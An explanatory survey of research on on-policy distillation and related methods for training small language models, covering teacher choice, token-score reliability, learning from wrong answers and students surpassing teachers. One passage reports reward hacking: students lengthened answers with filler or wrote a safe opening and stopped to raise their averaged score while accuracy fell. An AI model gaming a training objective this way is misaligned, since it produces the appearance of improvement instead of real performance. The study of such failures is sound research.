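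Wang and colleagues explain their result with a measure called informativeness, which is the average token score on the student's correct answers minus the average on its wrong ones. It stayed negative for the 4B GRPO teacher, meaning wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones. But it was also negative at first for the best teacher and became positive only during training, so anyone using it to choose a teacher in advance would have rejected the best one.

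### The student's own size

In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), one teacher, Qwen3-8B, trained students of three sizes. The table shows averages over three mathematics tests, with the teacher and students answering without long reasoning. The teacher scored 59.5. The last column shows the share of problems that each student solved at least once in 32 or 48 tries before distillation.

| Student | Before | After | Share of teacher's score | Gap recovered | Solved at least once before |
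|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.7 | 54.9 | 92% | 73% | 73.6 |
| 1.7B | 29.4 | 44.0 | 74% | 49% | 64.6 |
| 0.6B | 4.8 | 32.8 | 55% | 51% | 51.2 |

The smaller the student, the further it stayed below its teacher. The 0.6B student closed about as much of its gap as the 1.7B student, but it scored almost nothing at the start, and part of its gain came from learning to write its answer in a recognisable format.

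Across every combination of student, test and training route, no student's success rate on a single try rose above the share of problems it could already solve in many tries before training. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they allowed up to 1,024 tries per problem, as the untrained student nearly caught up with the distilled ones. One of the exceptions is the 4B student in *Solving Without Stopping*. When it was allowed to reason at length, the number of AIME 2026 problems it could solve at least once rose from 12 to 21 out of 30.

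The student's size also affects which teacher suits it. *SOD* (2026), a study of small models that use tools, reports that replacing a 4B teacher with a 14B one lowered a 0.6B student's average accuracy under ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD). *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares how closely different teachers' signals match the changes that would help a student most. For a 0.6B student, the best signals came from the student itself after it had seen correct examples. For a 1.7B student, an 8B teacher was best on a set of yes-or-no questions, though this measures the training signal, not the student's final score.

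### Why scores become less reliable late in an answer

OPD relies on the teacher's judgement of text it would not have written. To test that judgement, Li and colleagues took long answers by a student, cut them off at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 of the student's tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. The decline can begin much sooner. In *Less is More* (2026), a teacher that solved 65.3% of problems on its own solved 62.7% after 100 tokens from the student and 51.75% after 300.

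One reason is that the teacher predicts how a text will continue, so it doesn't penalise a wrong answer that follows from an earlier mistake. After a mistake, the scores of later tokens increasingly measure whether the student has stayed consistent with it.

The teacher also becomes less certain. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 32B teacher continue answers started by a 1.5B student. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher became less accurate and less confident in its most likely next token, though it stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. An uncertain teacher gives weaker corrections. The log-probabilities of a good token and a bad one differ by 4.6 if the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01, but by only 0.4 if it gives them 0.30 and 0.20. With so little correction, the student drifts further from text the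 teacher can judge well.

This limits how long the answers used in training can usefully be. Li and colleagues got the best results with limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With a limit of 15,000, training became unstable, first at the ends of the answers and then towards the beginning. Liu and colleagues found that performance improved up to about 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and fell at 39,000. To counter this, they added a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident. A 7B student trained this way averaged 2.57 points higher on six tests of mathematics and code than one trained with ordinary OPD.

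Length alone may not explain why the teacher becomes less accurate later in an answer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's accuracy fell along the student's wrong answers but held steady or improved along correct ones. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) found the opposite pattern when the teacher was a copy of the student that had seen the solution, with the teacher's preferences becoming more reliable later in the answer.

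Averaging the scores over all the tokens in an answer causes another problem, because the student can improve its average by writing more. Suppose a wrong answer has 100 tokens whose scores add up to −40, an average of −0.4. If the student adds 900 filler tokens that score zero, the average improves to −0.04. Wang and colleagues observed a 1.7B student whose answers grew until they hit the length limit, while its average score rose and its accuracy fell. Another student learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop. Limiting extreme scores prevented both problems. Thinking Machines had called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher finds the student's behaviour likely. That may be true of the measure, but a training procedure that averages it can still have loopholes.

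Token scores don't easily teach a student when to stop, even without averaging. In *Solving Without Stopping*, students that reasoned at length soon began to run on until they were cut off. In a typical cut-off answer, the teacher never gave the token that ends the reasoning a probability above about one in ten million. When a student did stop by itself, the teacher usually gave that token a high probability too. Training could therefore preserve good stops but not teach new ones. The smallest student's early stops had almost all come after wrong answers, and it kept hardly any of them.

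### When OPD beats copying

An older theoretical result makes OPD's success puzzling. If the expert's demonstrations are clean and the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, copying is the best possible method in the worst case, and the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the length of the answer. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes if the expert makes random mistakes.

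Suppose an expert makes a random slip in 5% of its steps. Only 0.6% of its 100-step answers will be free of slips, and after the first slip, the rest of a demonstration may no longer show how to solve the original problem. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations a student needs to learn by copying the expert grows exponentially with length, and going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies it by about 170. If the student instead writes the answer and asks the expert for the next step at every point, a slip by the expert at one step doesn't spoil its advice at the others, and doubling the length multiplies the amount of data needed by about four at most.

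The method in the proof differs from ordinary OPD in that the student always writes its most likely token instead of drawing one at random. When Sriraman and colleagues tested this version on adding 31 numbers with a very noisy expert, the student learned the task perfectly, while students trained by copying or ordinary OPD learned nothing. On GSM8K, with a 1B teacher made so random that it solved no problems, only one form of this version made any progress. With a normal teacher, every on-policy method beat copying on GSM8K, which the theory doesn't predict. A likely reason is that the 270-million-parameter student was too small to represent its teacher exactly, which the theory assumes it can do.

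The theory also assumes that the expert is equally reliable whatever the student has written, but real teachers often get worse as the student's text grows longer. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that OPD will beat copying with real models. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a 1.7B student learned agent tasks from several specialised teachers. With 1.7B teachers, copying and OPD recovered similar shares of the teachers' skill. With 8B teachers, copying recovered 99.3% and OPD only 73.3%, but the student's scores on other kinds of task fell by 14.8 points with copying and 3.3 with OPD.

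## What a small model learns from wrong answers

A low token score, like a wrong answer in a training set, marks a mistake without providing a better alternative. Students still improve on this kind of signal, sometimes as much as students trained on right answers. Part of the explanation is that when training lowers the probability of a mistaken token, the total probability of the other tokens rises.

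### Where the lost probability goes

Before it writes a token, a language model calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If z_v is the logit of token v, the token's probability is

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. On-policy distillation and most reinforcement learning push the logits in the direction that increases A · log p_y, where y is the token the student wrote and A is its advantage. With step size η, one update changes the logits as follows:

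- the written token y: η · A · (1 − p_y)
- any other token v: −η · A · p_v

If A is negative, the written token's logit falls in proportion to 1 − p_y, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability.

Suppose only three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the step size is 1. Penalising the third token with an advantage of −1 changes the logits by +0.60, +0.30 and −0.90. The table shows the resulting probabilities and their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly.

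| Update | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Penalise the third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Penalise the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Reward the first | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Penalising the student's most likely token raises the probability of both alternatives, so the student will sample them more often, whereas rewarding that token lowers the probability of both. The penalty is also small when the token's probability is close to 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.01 from its logit, so the student keeps basic grammar even when it appears in wrong answers.

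Penalising an unlikely token instead makes the most likely token even more likely. The second token drops to 0.26 although its logit rose, because the first token's logit rose more. For small steps, an unpenalised token gains probability only if its probability plus the penalised token's exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities. For the second token, the total is 0.40, below the required 0.46. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) finds the same dependence on the student's current probabilities in on-policy distillation. If the student gives a token almost no probability, that probability barely changes even when the teacher favours the token. A more likely token's probability can change much more, sometimes against the teacher's preference.

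These are the effects of single draws. Averaged over every token the student might write at one position, the change in a token's logit is η · p_v · (A_v − Ā), where Ā is the average advantage at that position. If every token received the same penalty, the changes would cancel out. On average, a token's logit rises if its advantage is above Ā and falls if it is below, whether the advantage itself is positive or negative.

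### Penalties without a floor

A reward loses its effect as the token's probability approaches 1. A penalty has no such limit, because log p has no lower bound and the gradient on the token's logit stays close to its maximum as p approaches zero. Five consecutive penalties on the third token would lower its probability to about 0.00002. They would also lower the probability of the unpenalised second token from 0.30 to 0.02.

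Training on a fixed collection of wrong answers keeps lowering their probability, however small it already is. Because wrong answers share much of their wording with right ones, this can make the right ones less probable too. On-policy training partly protects against this, since a student that stops writing a token also stops receiving penalties for it.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, ran into this problem when they tried to use a teacher's failures. Developers who distil reasoning models usually keep the teacher's correct solutions and throw the rest away. Xu and colleagues took an open collection of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to copy 78,000 correct ones. They then trained it on 53,000 pairs, each with a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), minimises

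L = −log P(y_w | x) / |y_w| + α · log P(y_l | x) / |y_l|

Here y_w is the right solution, y_l is the wrong one, |y| is the number of tokens, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike direct preference optimisation (DPO), this loss does not use a frozen copy of the student to limit how far training moves the student from its starting point.

With equal weights (α = 1) and a high learning rate, the student's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark reached about 81% and then collapsed, as the probabilities of right and wrong solutions both fell sharply. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, the student kept its gains. The scores below are averages over five mathematics and science tests.

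| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Right solutions, three passes | 41.9 |
| Then DPO | 47.2 |
| Then equal weights, lower learning rate | 47.7 |
| Then REDI | 48.3 |
| Right solutions, five passes | 45.8 |
| Then REDI | 49.5 |

Copying right solutions had stopped helping after about five passes, so the further 3.7 points probably came from the wrong ones. Lowering α to 0.5 or 0.2 tended to reduce the student's peak, which supports this. But the advantage over a well-tuned DPO run is only about one point. Some of the "wrong" solutions may also have been right, because Xu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if two automatic checks agreed. DeepSeek's own 1.5B student, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 48.6. Xu and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself, so their results compare teaching methods but don't show how close the student came to its teacher.

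### Students that see only their mistakes

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from wrong answers alone, without a teacher. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and an automatic check marked each one correct or incorrect. The researchers trained one copy of the model only on its correct solutions, each with a reward of +1, and another only on its incorrect ones, each with a reward of −1.

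The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single try and at least once in 256 tries.

| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

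The copy that never trained on a correct solution did nearly as well on one try as the copy trained with GRPO. It also kept the full range of problems the model could solve with many tries, while training only on right answers narrowed that range. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, because rewards concentrate probability on solutions the model has already found, while penalties on likely tokens move probability to other tokens. On AIME 2025, however, the differences at 256 tries are only one to four problems.

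Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, so their derivation multiplies each logit change by an extra factor of p_y. This factor would make penalties on unlikely tokens much weaker. But their training divides each probability by its value before the update, which removes the factor at the first step, so the simpler formulas without it describe the training better.

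Researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning "thinking mode" switched off. Training that only penalized wrong answers raised its score on the MATH benchmark to 94.0%, while training only on right answers brought no improvement. The untrained model scores 94.5% with thinking mode on, so the penalties restored a skill the model had gained in earlier training.

How well training on wrong answers alone works depends on the starting model. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found worse failures.

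| Starting model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved | Improved |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Began to guess without reasoning | Wrote garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

All three improved when trained on both right and wrong answers. Penalties can also produce garbled text, because each penalty on a likely token shifts a little probability to every other token in the vocabulary, and nearly all of those are nonsense in any given sentence. Rewarding right answers pulls that probability back.

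Tang and colleagues also varied the penalties token by token. Larger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy and larger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it, as in the three-token example. They used this to design a method that initially doubles the weight of likely tokens in wrong answers and of unlikely tokens in right ones, then fades the extra weight over 200 steps. It raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on three mathematics tests from 48.3 to 53.2. Removing the extra weight from only the wrong answers, or only the right ones, lowered the average to 50.8. These scores are somewhat inflated because Tang and colleagues used the same tests to choose which saved version of each model to report.

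### Careless and convincing mistakes

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns more from a wrong answer caused by a subtle misuse of a theorem than from one caused by a missing answer box. To generate convincing mistakes, they trained a 7B model by rewarding wrong final answers instead of correct ones. The highest reward went to well-formatted solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly for the quality of their reasoning.

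They then used DPO on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The chosen answers were each model's own correct solutions. The rejected answers were either ordinary wrong ones, picked from many attempts, or the convincing wrong ones. The published averages divide the sum of seven test scores by eight, so the table shows recalculated averages.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary mistakes | Convincing mistakes |
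|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on ordinary mistakes made all three models worse. The 3B model's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 32.3 to 21.2, which is worse than random guessing. Training on convincing mistakes raised the models' average scores by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, though some individual test scores changed more. The 7B model gained 4.8 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and lost 3.5 on GPQA.

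The harm from careless mistakes fits DPO's effect on bold headings, where it exaggerated whatever separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If most wrong answers are also sloppy, the student can reduce its loss by writing more tidily, whereas a convincing wrong answer differs from the right one mainly in the error itself. An automatic classification of the errors is consistent with this explanation. Ordinary mistakes mostly had faulty logic, while the convincing ones mostly relied on a wrong fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument.

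The answers have to be wrong. In a separate test that started from the original 7B model, Di and colleagues dropped that requirement when they trained the model that writes the mistakes. Some of its answers could then be correct, and DPO would still penalise them. The student's mathematics average fell from 33.3 to 27.0, whereas the full method raised it to 34.5.

### Raising the teacher's answers and lowering the student's

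Without an answer key, a distillation method can treat the student's own answers as the worse ones and use the teacher to decide how hard to push them down. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DISTILLM-2*, do this with two different measures of distance. With T for the teacher's distribution and S for the student's, they are

- on the teacher's answers: KL(T ‖ αT + (1 − α)S)
- on the student's answers: KL(S ‖ (1 − α)T + αS)

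The first is a variant of forward KL and raises the student's probability where the teacher's is high. The second is a variant of reverse KL and lowers the student's probability where the teacher's is low. Mixing in a share α of the other distribution caps the log ratio for any token at log(1/α). In the earlier calculation, the student's and teacher's probabilities for the mistaken "=" had a log ratio of 3.69. With α at 0.1, the ratio falls to 2.10, and it could not exceed 2.30 even if the teacher's probability were zero.

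The ceiling seems to matter in practice. An earlier method replaced DPO's frozen copy of the student with the teacher. Because the teacher gives the student's answers very low probabilities, training kept making those answers less likely, and the student began to write degenerate sentences.

Ko and colleagues trained three student models on 50,000 chat instructions. They scored each student by its win rate against older chat models, averaged over three sets of instructions.

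| Teacher and student | Student before | Copying | DistiLLM-2 | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B | 30.3 | 41.8 | 58.7 | 76.1 | 62% |
| Mistral-7B, Danube2-1.8B | 27.0 | 40.1 | 56.4 | 83.0 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B | 28.6 | 50.3 | 74.8 | 90.1 | 75% |

The students scored at least 16 points higher than the copies trained on the teacher's answers, but at least 15 points lower than their teachers. Contrasting the two kinds of answer accounts for less than half of the lead over copying. DistiLLM, the researchers' previous method, already averaged 56.4, 52.4 and 70.3 without it. On one of the three sets of instructions, adding the contrast to DistiLLM raised the score by 2.1 points, and two adjustments to the training schedule raised it by another 2.9.

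Ko and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the student's answers with better ones, closer to the teacher's. Results also got worse when they replaced the teacher's answers with those of stronger models. A negative example seems to work best when it is something the student would write.

### A fixed penalty instead of a teacher

DistiLLM-2 still uses the teacher to decide which tokens to penalize. Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* that on-policy distillation (OPD) hardly needs the teacher for this. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, and its usual teacher was a 4B model from the same family.

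They first checked the teacher's scores against an answer key. For each of 500 problems, they took one right and one wrong solution by the student and looked at the scores on the tokens of the final answer. A score had the wrong sign if it was negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one.

| Teacher | Right answers scored negative | Wrong answers scored positive | Wrong sign overall |
|---|---|---|---|
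| 4B | 20.4% | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| 30B-A3B | – | – | 34.7% |
| 235B-A22B | 97.8% | 3.4% | 50.6% |

The largest teacher had the highest share of wrong signs, about half, as expected by chance, but this barely affected learning. Ding and Zhang trained one student only on solutions with wrong-signed scores, another only on solutions without them, and a third on everything. All three reached similar accuracy.

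More than half of the tokens had scores smaller than 0.0001 in size, mostly because student and teacher were both nearly certain. The student gained nothing from training on the tokens it found most likely, whether the scores came from the teacher or were random. It learned as well from only the 20% it found least likely as from all the tokens.

The central experiment replaced the teacher with a fixed score for each of those unlikely tokens. A score of −0.5 improved the student steadily and roughly matched OPD. A score of +0.2 destroyed the student within 40 steps, as its answers shrank almost to nothing and then turned into gibberish.

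Finally, they made the penalty depend on entropy:

A = −1/2 − (H − H_min) / [2(H_max − H_min)]

H is the entropy at the token's position, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values among the selected tokens in the same answer. The score runs from −0.5, where the student was most certain, to −1, where it was least certain. During training, this version reached 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 35.1% for OPD. Reversing the scale, so that the most certain tokens got the largest penalties, did slightly worse than the fixed score. The method, which Ding and Zhang call On-Policy Self-Adaptation, uses no teacher, answer key or hints.

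The final tests averaged 32 tries per problem. The middle column covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition, HMMT 2025.

| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | Three competitions | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking mode off | 13.4 | 9.6 | 4,457 |
| OPD with the 4B teacher | 32.1 | 22.2 | 15,286 |
| GRPO | 34.0 | 24.8 | 19,108 |
| Entropy-scaled penalties | 48.9 | 35.8 | 23,205 |
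| Untrained, thinking mode on | 46.6 | 35.2 | – |
| Entropy-scaled penalties, thinking mode on | 52.5 | 40.7 | – |

### Whether the teacher was unnecessary

Ding and Zhang conclude that OPD may work mainly by suppressing the student's unlikely tokens, which requires no teacher. The fixed-penalty result is strong evidence that some of OPD's gains arise this way, but the evidence that the teacher's scores are noise is weaker.

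Final-answer tokens are a poor place to look for a teacher's judgement, because a teacher may penalise the start of a mistake and not the answer it leads to, as Thinking Machines' ice-cube example showed. The sign of the score is also a poor measure. The 235B teacher gave negative scores to nearly all the right answers and nearly all the wrong ones, and a penalty shared by every possible token at a position cancels out on average. The comparison of solutions with and without wrong signs has a related weakness, because the students still trained on the teacher's scores for all the other tokens in those solutions.

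The largest problem is that the student could already do almost as well without this training. Switching on thinking mode raised its average from 9.6 to 35.2. The entropy-scaled penalties raised it to 35.8 and made its answers about five times as long, with many more words such as "wait" and "but". When Ding and Zhang left out positions where such words were among the five most likely tokens, most of the gain disappeared. The penalties seem to have led the student back to a way of reasoning that it already had, much as Zhu and colleagues' penalties did with Qwen3-4B. Although no teacher took part in the last stage of training, larger models had helped to teach the student this way of reasoning earlier, when Alibaba's researchers distilled Qwen3-1.7B from them.

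Hidden skill doesn't account for all of the improvement. With thinking mode on, the trained student still scored 5.5 points higher on average than the untrained one. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which always reasons at length, gained 5.4 points on AIME 2024. That is much less than the 38.8 points Qwen3-4B gained with thinking mode off, though the Olmo model started at 71.9 and had less room to improve.

The penalties also did more than suppress unlikely tokens. At test time, Ding and Zhang sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 80% of the probability, so most unlikely tokens could not have appeared even without penalties. When they penalised only the least likely 10% of tokens, almost none of which were the student's first choice, the student did much worse than when they penalised 20%, 30% or 40%. The useful penalties must therefore have included some on reasonable options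 where the student was unsure. Ding and Zhang suggest that penalising these options spreads probability more evenly among them. But the average effect of equal penalties on all of them is zero, so the logit arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the reflective words gained probability.

The choice of teacher makes a large difference in OPD, and it would make little difference if OPD were only suppression. In experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, an unsuitable teacher taught a student almost nothing or even undid its earlier training. Ko and colleagues found that a 0.5B student's win rate over its untrained version was 66.3% with a 1.8B teacher, 74.9% with a 7B teacher and 76.8% with a 14B teacher, although the student also trained on the teachers' answers. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) shows theoretically that ordinary OPD can raise or lower a student's expected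 reward, depending on whether the teacher's choices suit what the student will do next.

A teacher can also help distinguish unlikely tokens that should become more likely from those that shouldn't. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) gives an example of two tokens. The student gives the first a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, while the second gets 0.0001 and 0.001. Both tokens get the same score, log 10, because the teacher's probability is ten times the student's, but the teacher gives only the first a high probability. A fixed penalty would make both less likely. When the researchers selected tokens by score, replacing those to which both models gave a probability of at most 1% improved training.

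It is less clear how much a teacher can pass on one token at a time. Wang and colleagues replaced single tokens in a student's answers with the teacher's choice and let the student continue, which raised the student's success rate from 9.9% to 11.3%. The gain was 3.3 points with 16 tokens from the teacher and 16.5 points with 128. Most of the benefit came from longer stretches of the teacher's reasoning. The experiment changed the student's text without training the student, so it measures what the teacher can add to an answer, not how much a student can learn from the teacher's scores.

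The two readings predict different results when the teacher has learned something the student has not. Suppose a teacher is first trained on an invented convention in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 7 + 3 × 4 is 40. Three copies of a student that has never seen the convention, all with thinking mode on from the start, could then be trained in different ways. The first would get this teacher's scores, the second would get scores from an identical teacher that never learned the convention, and the third would get fixed penalties on its least likely tokens. The student would have to write addition-first steps occasionally, or the teacher would have none to score. If OPD only suppresses unlikely tokens, all three copies should assign more probability to 19. If it transfers what the teacher has learned, the first should move towards 40. Running the same comparison on competition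 problems, with an ordinary stronger teacher in place of the one trained on the convention, would show how much of the usual gain depends on the teacher.

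## How a small model can outperform its teacher

If distillation worked perfectly, the student would give every possible next token the same probability as its teacher does. It would then give every complete answer the same probability too, so with the same sampling settings it would get the same average score on any test. If the teacher solved 7 + 3 × 4 70% of the time, so would the student. To outperform its teacher, a student has to differ from it in ways that raise its score.

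Researchers have tried removing the teacher's mistakes before training, protecting what the student already does better, pushing the student further in the direction the teacher improved, and adding information the teacher doesn't have. The student often also gets practice the teacher never had, as did the 3B student that outperformed its 8B teacher on GSM8K. We can learn little about model size from such a result unless the teacher gets the same help.

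### Discarding the teacher's mistakes

Suppose a teacher writes 100 answers and 70 are right. A critic that accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones would keep about 66 right answers and 6 wrong ones. About 92% of the remaining answers are right, so a student that copied them perfectly would be right more often than its teacher. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, describe the target of this training as

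P(x) ∝ P_T(x) · A(x)

Here P_T is the teacher's distribution, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the text x and 0 if it doesn't.

In the experiment, GPT-3 wrote 6.5 million statements about everyday causes and effects, such as that a person who starts running gets in shape. Human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample. The researchers collected 10,000 human judgements of GPT-3's statements and used 8,000 of them to train the critic, RoBERTa-Large, a small model suited to classifying text. At its strictest setting, the critic kept 38% of the statements, and raters accepted 96.4% of those. The student was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

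| Model | Share of its inferences that raters accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before training | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| Student, all of GPT-3's statements | 78.4% |
| Student, statements written by people | 81.5% |
| Student, statements the strictest critic accepted | 87.5% |

The student outperformed GPT-3 even without the critic. West and colleagues suggest that it benefited from specialising in one kind of statement. Adding the critic raised the student's score by another 9.1 points. The critic was trained to recognise good statements partly using judgments from human raters, not GPT-3.

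West and colleagues describe the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, but they are comparing it with the largest GPT-3 model, which wrote only the events, such as "X starts running". A smaller version called Curie wrote the inferences, because using the largest one would have cost too much. The researchers also didn't test GPT-3 with the critic filtering its answers, since the critic might reject every answer to some questions. That combination would probably have outperformed the student, since 96.4% of the statements the critic accepted were acceptable, although those statements concerned different events from the student's.

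*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea without a large teacher. GPT-2 XL wrote general statements such as "birds can fly", under rules that kept them short. Crowd workers labelled about 12,000 of these statements as valid or invalid, and the researchers trained another RoBERTa-Large critic on the labels. GPT-2 XL then trained on the statements the critic accepted, and the cycle repeated. The share of its statements that were valid before filtering rose from 45% to 58% and then 62%.

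After a critic filtered GPT-2 XL's outputs, more than 90% of those that remained were valid, compared with 82% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no critic, and without one GPT-2 XL was still 20 points behind. The result shows that a small model and a critic can together outperform a large model working alone. GPT-3 had also suggested many of the concepts that GPT-2 XL wrote about.

### When different strengths are enough

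A student can be worse than its teacher on most questions and still have a higher average. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, divide a task into the cases where the student has a lower loss and the cases where the teacher does. The student is better overall if

student's total advantage where it is better > student's total deficit where the teacher is better

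The theorem replaces the deficit in this condition with an upper limit. That limit shrinks as the student gets more examples of the cases where the teacher is better, but it doesn't reach zero if the student is too small to copy the teacher in those cases. The theorem doesn't give a value for a real pair of models, so it can't predict which students will succeed. It does suggest copying the teacher only where the teacher is better.

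Feng and colleagues first fine-tune the student and teacher on the same data and measure their losses on each training example, L_S for the student and L_T for the teacher. During distillation, the weight on copying the teacher is L_S / (L_S + L_T), and the rest goes to learning the reference answer. If the student's loss is three times the teacher's, 75% of the weight goes to copying. The student also learns from versions of the teacher saved earlier in its training, which are easier to imitate.

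Feng and colleagues tested a 3B Llama student with an 8B Llama teacher, mostly on Japanese medical tasks. At finding medical terms in text, the student scored 0.711 and the teacher 0.667. The student's leads on individual test items added up to 33.3, and its deficits to 20.4. On medical exam questions, however, the student scored 0.523 and the teacher 0.547, and across all the tasks the student averaged slightly lower, at 0.763 against 0.773. This comparison is fairer than most because the teacher had trained on the same data. The researchers report the scores of each student's best saved version, which may slightly overstate its performance.

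### Students that pass their teachers and fall back

A student can also lose strengths if training continues too long. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation (OPD) in agents that take many steps to complete a task. A Gemma-4-E4B student began with a success rate of 16.5% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, while its 31B teacher succeeded in 68.9%. The student reached 82.8% during training, then fell to 73.7%, a pattern Zhong and colleagues call distillation overshoot.

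They used two pairs of models and two further sets of tasks, the online shop WebShop and ScienceWorld, which consists of simple science experiments.

| Student and tasks | Before | Peak | End | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, ALFWorld | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, WebShop | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ScienceWorld | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, ALFWorld | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 68.9 |
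| Gemma-4-E4B, WebShop | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, ScienceWorld | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.1 |

The student passed its teacher at some point in five of the six cases. The Qwen teacher had 27 billion parameters.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects of OPD. It repairs the student's weak decisions, but it also erodes good decisions to which the teacher assigns low probability. Their version of OPD uses forward KL, which lowers the logit of any token that the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does, even if the student went on to complete the task.

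In one task, the Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. At first it gave the action "go to microwave" a probability of about 0.0001. After 15 updates this had risen to 0.87, and the student could complete the task. Meanwhile, the probability of "heat apple", which the student already got right at the start, fell from 0.82 to 0.58. The teacher gave "heat apple" a probability of only 0.076.

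At its peak, the Gemma student solved 57.4% of the tasks that its teacher usually failed, while the teacher solved 4.7%. Judging from the overall scores, these were just under a third of all tasks, so they added about 16.6 points to the student's overall lead. The student lost about 2.7 points to the teacher on the remaining tasks, which left it 13.9 points ahead overall. By the end of training, its gain on the tasks the teacher usually failed had fallen to about 10.7 points, and its loss on the rest had grown to about 6.0.

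The evidence for erosion is suggestive but partly circular. For each of 25 tasks that the Qwen student could solve at its peak but not at the end, the researchers looked at the action whose probability had fallen most. In 92% of the tasks, the teacher gave that action a lower probability than the student did. Picking the largest fall will always find an action that became less likely, but the falls were much smaller in tasks the student could still solve (typically 7-fold, compared with 41-fold).

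### A model with two decisions

Zhong and colleagues show how overshoot can happen with a task that requires two correct decisions. The student makes them correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the teacher with q₁ and q₂. Their success rates are p₁p₂ and q₁q₂. During distillation, each of the student's probabilities changes at the rate

dp_i/dt = λ_i · p_i · (1 − p_i) · (q_i − p_i)

where λ_i sets how fast that decision is learned. Each probability moves steadily towards the teacher's and never crosses it.

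In their example, the teacher makes each of the two decisions correctly 83% of the time, so its success rate is 0.83 × 0.83, or 68.9%. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so its success rate is 9.9%. It learns the weak decision 40 times as fast as the strong one (λ is 1 for the weak decision and 0.025 for the strong one). Solving the equations gives the following path, in arbitrary units of time.

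| Time | Strong decision | Weak decision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.741 | 73.3% |
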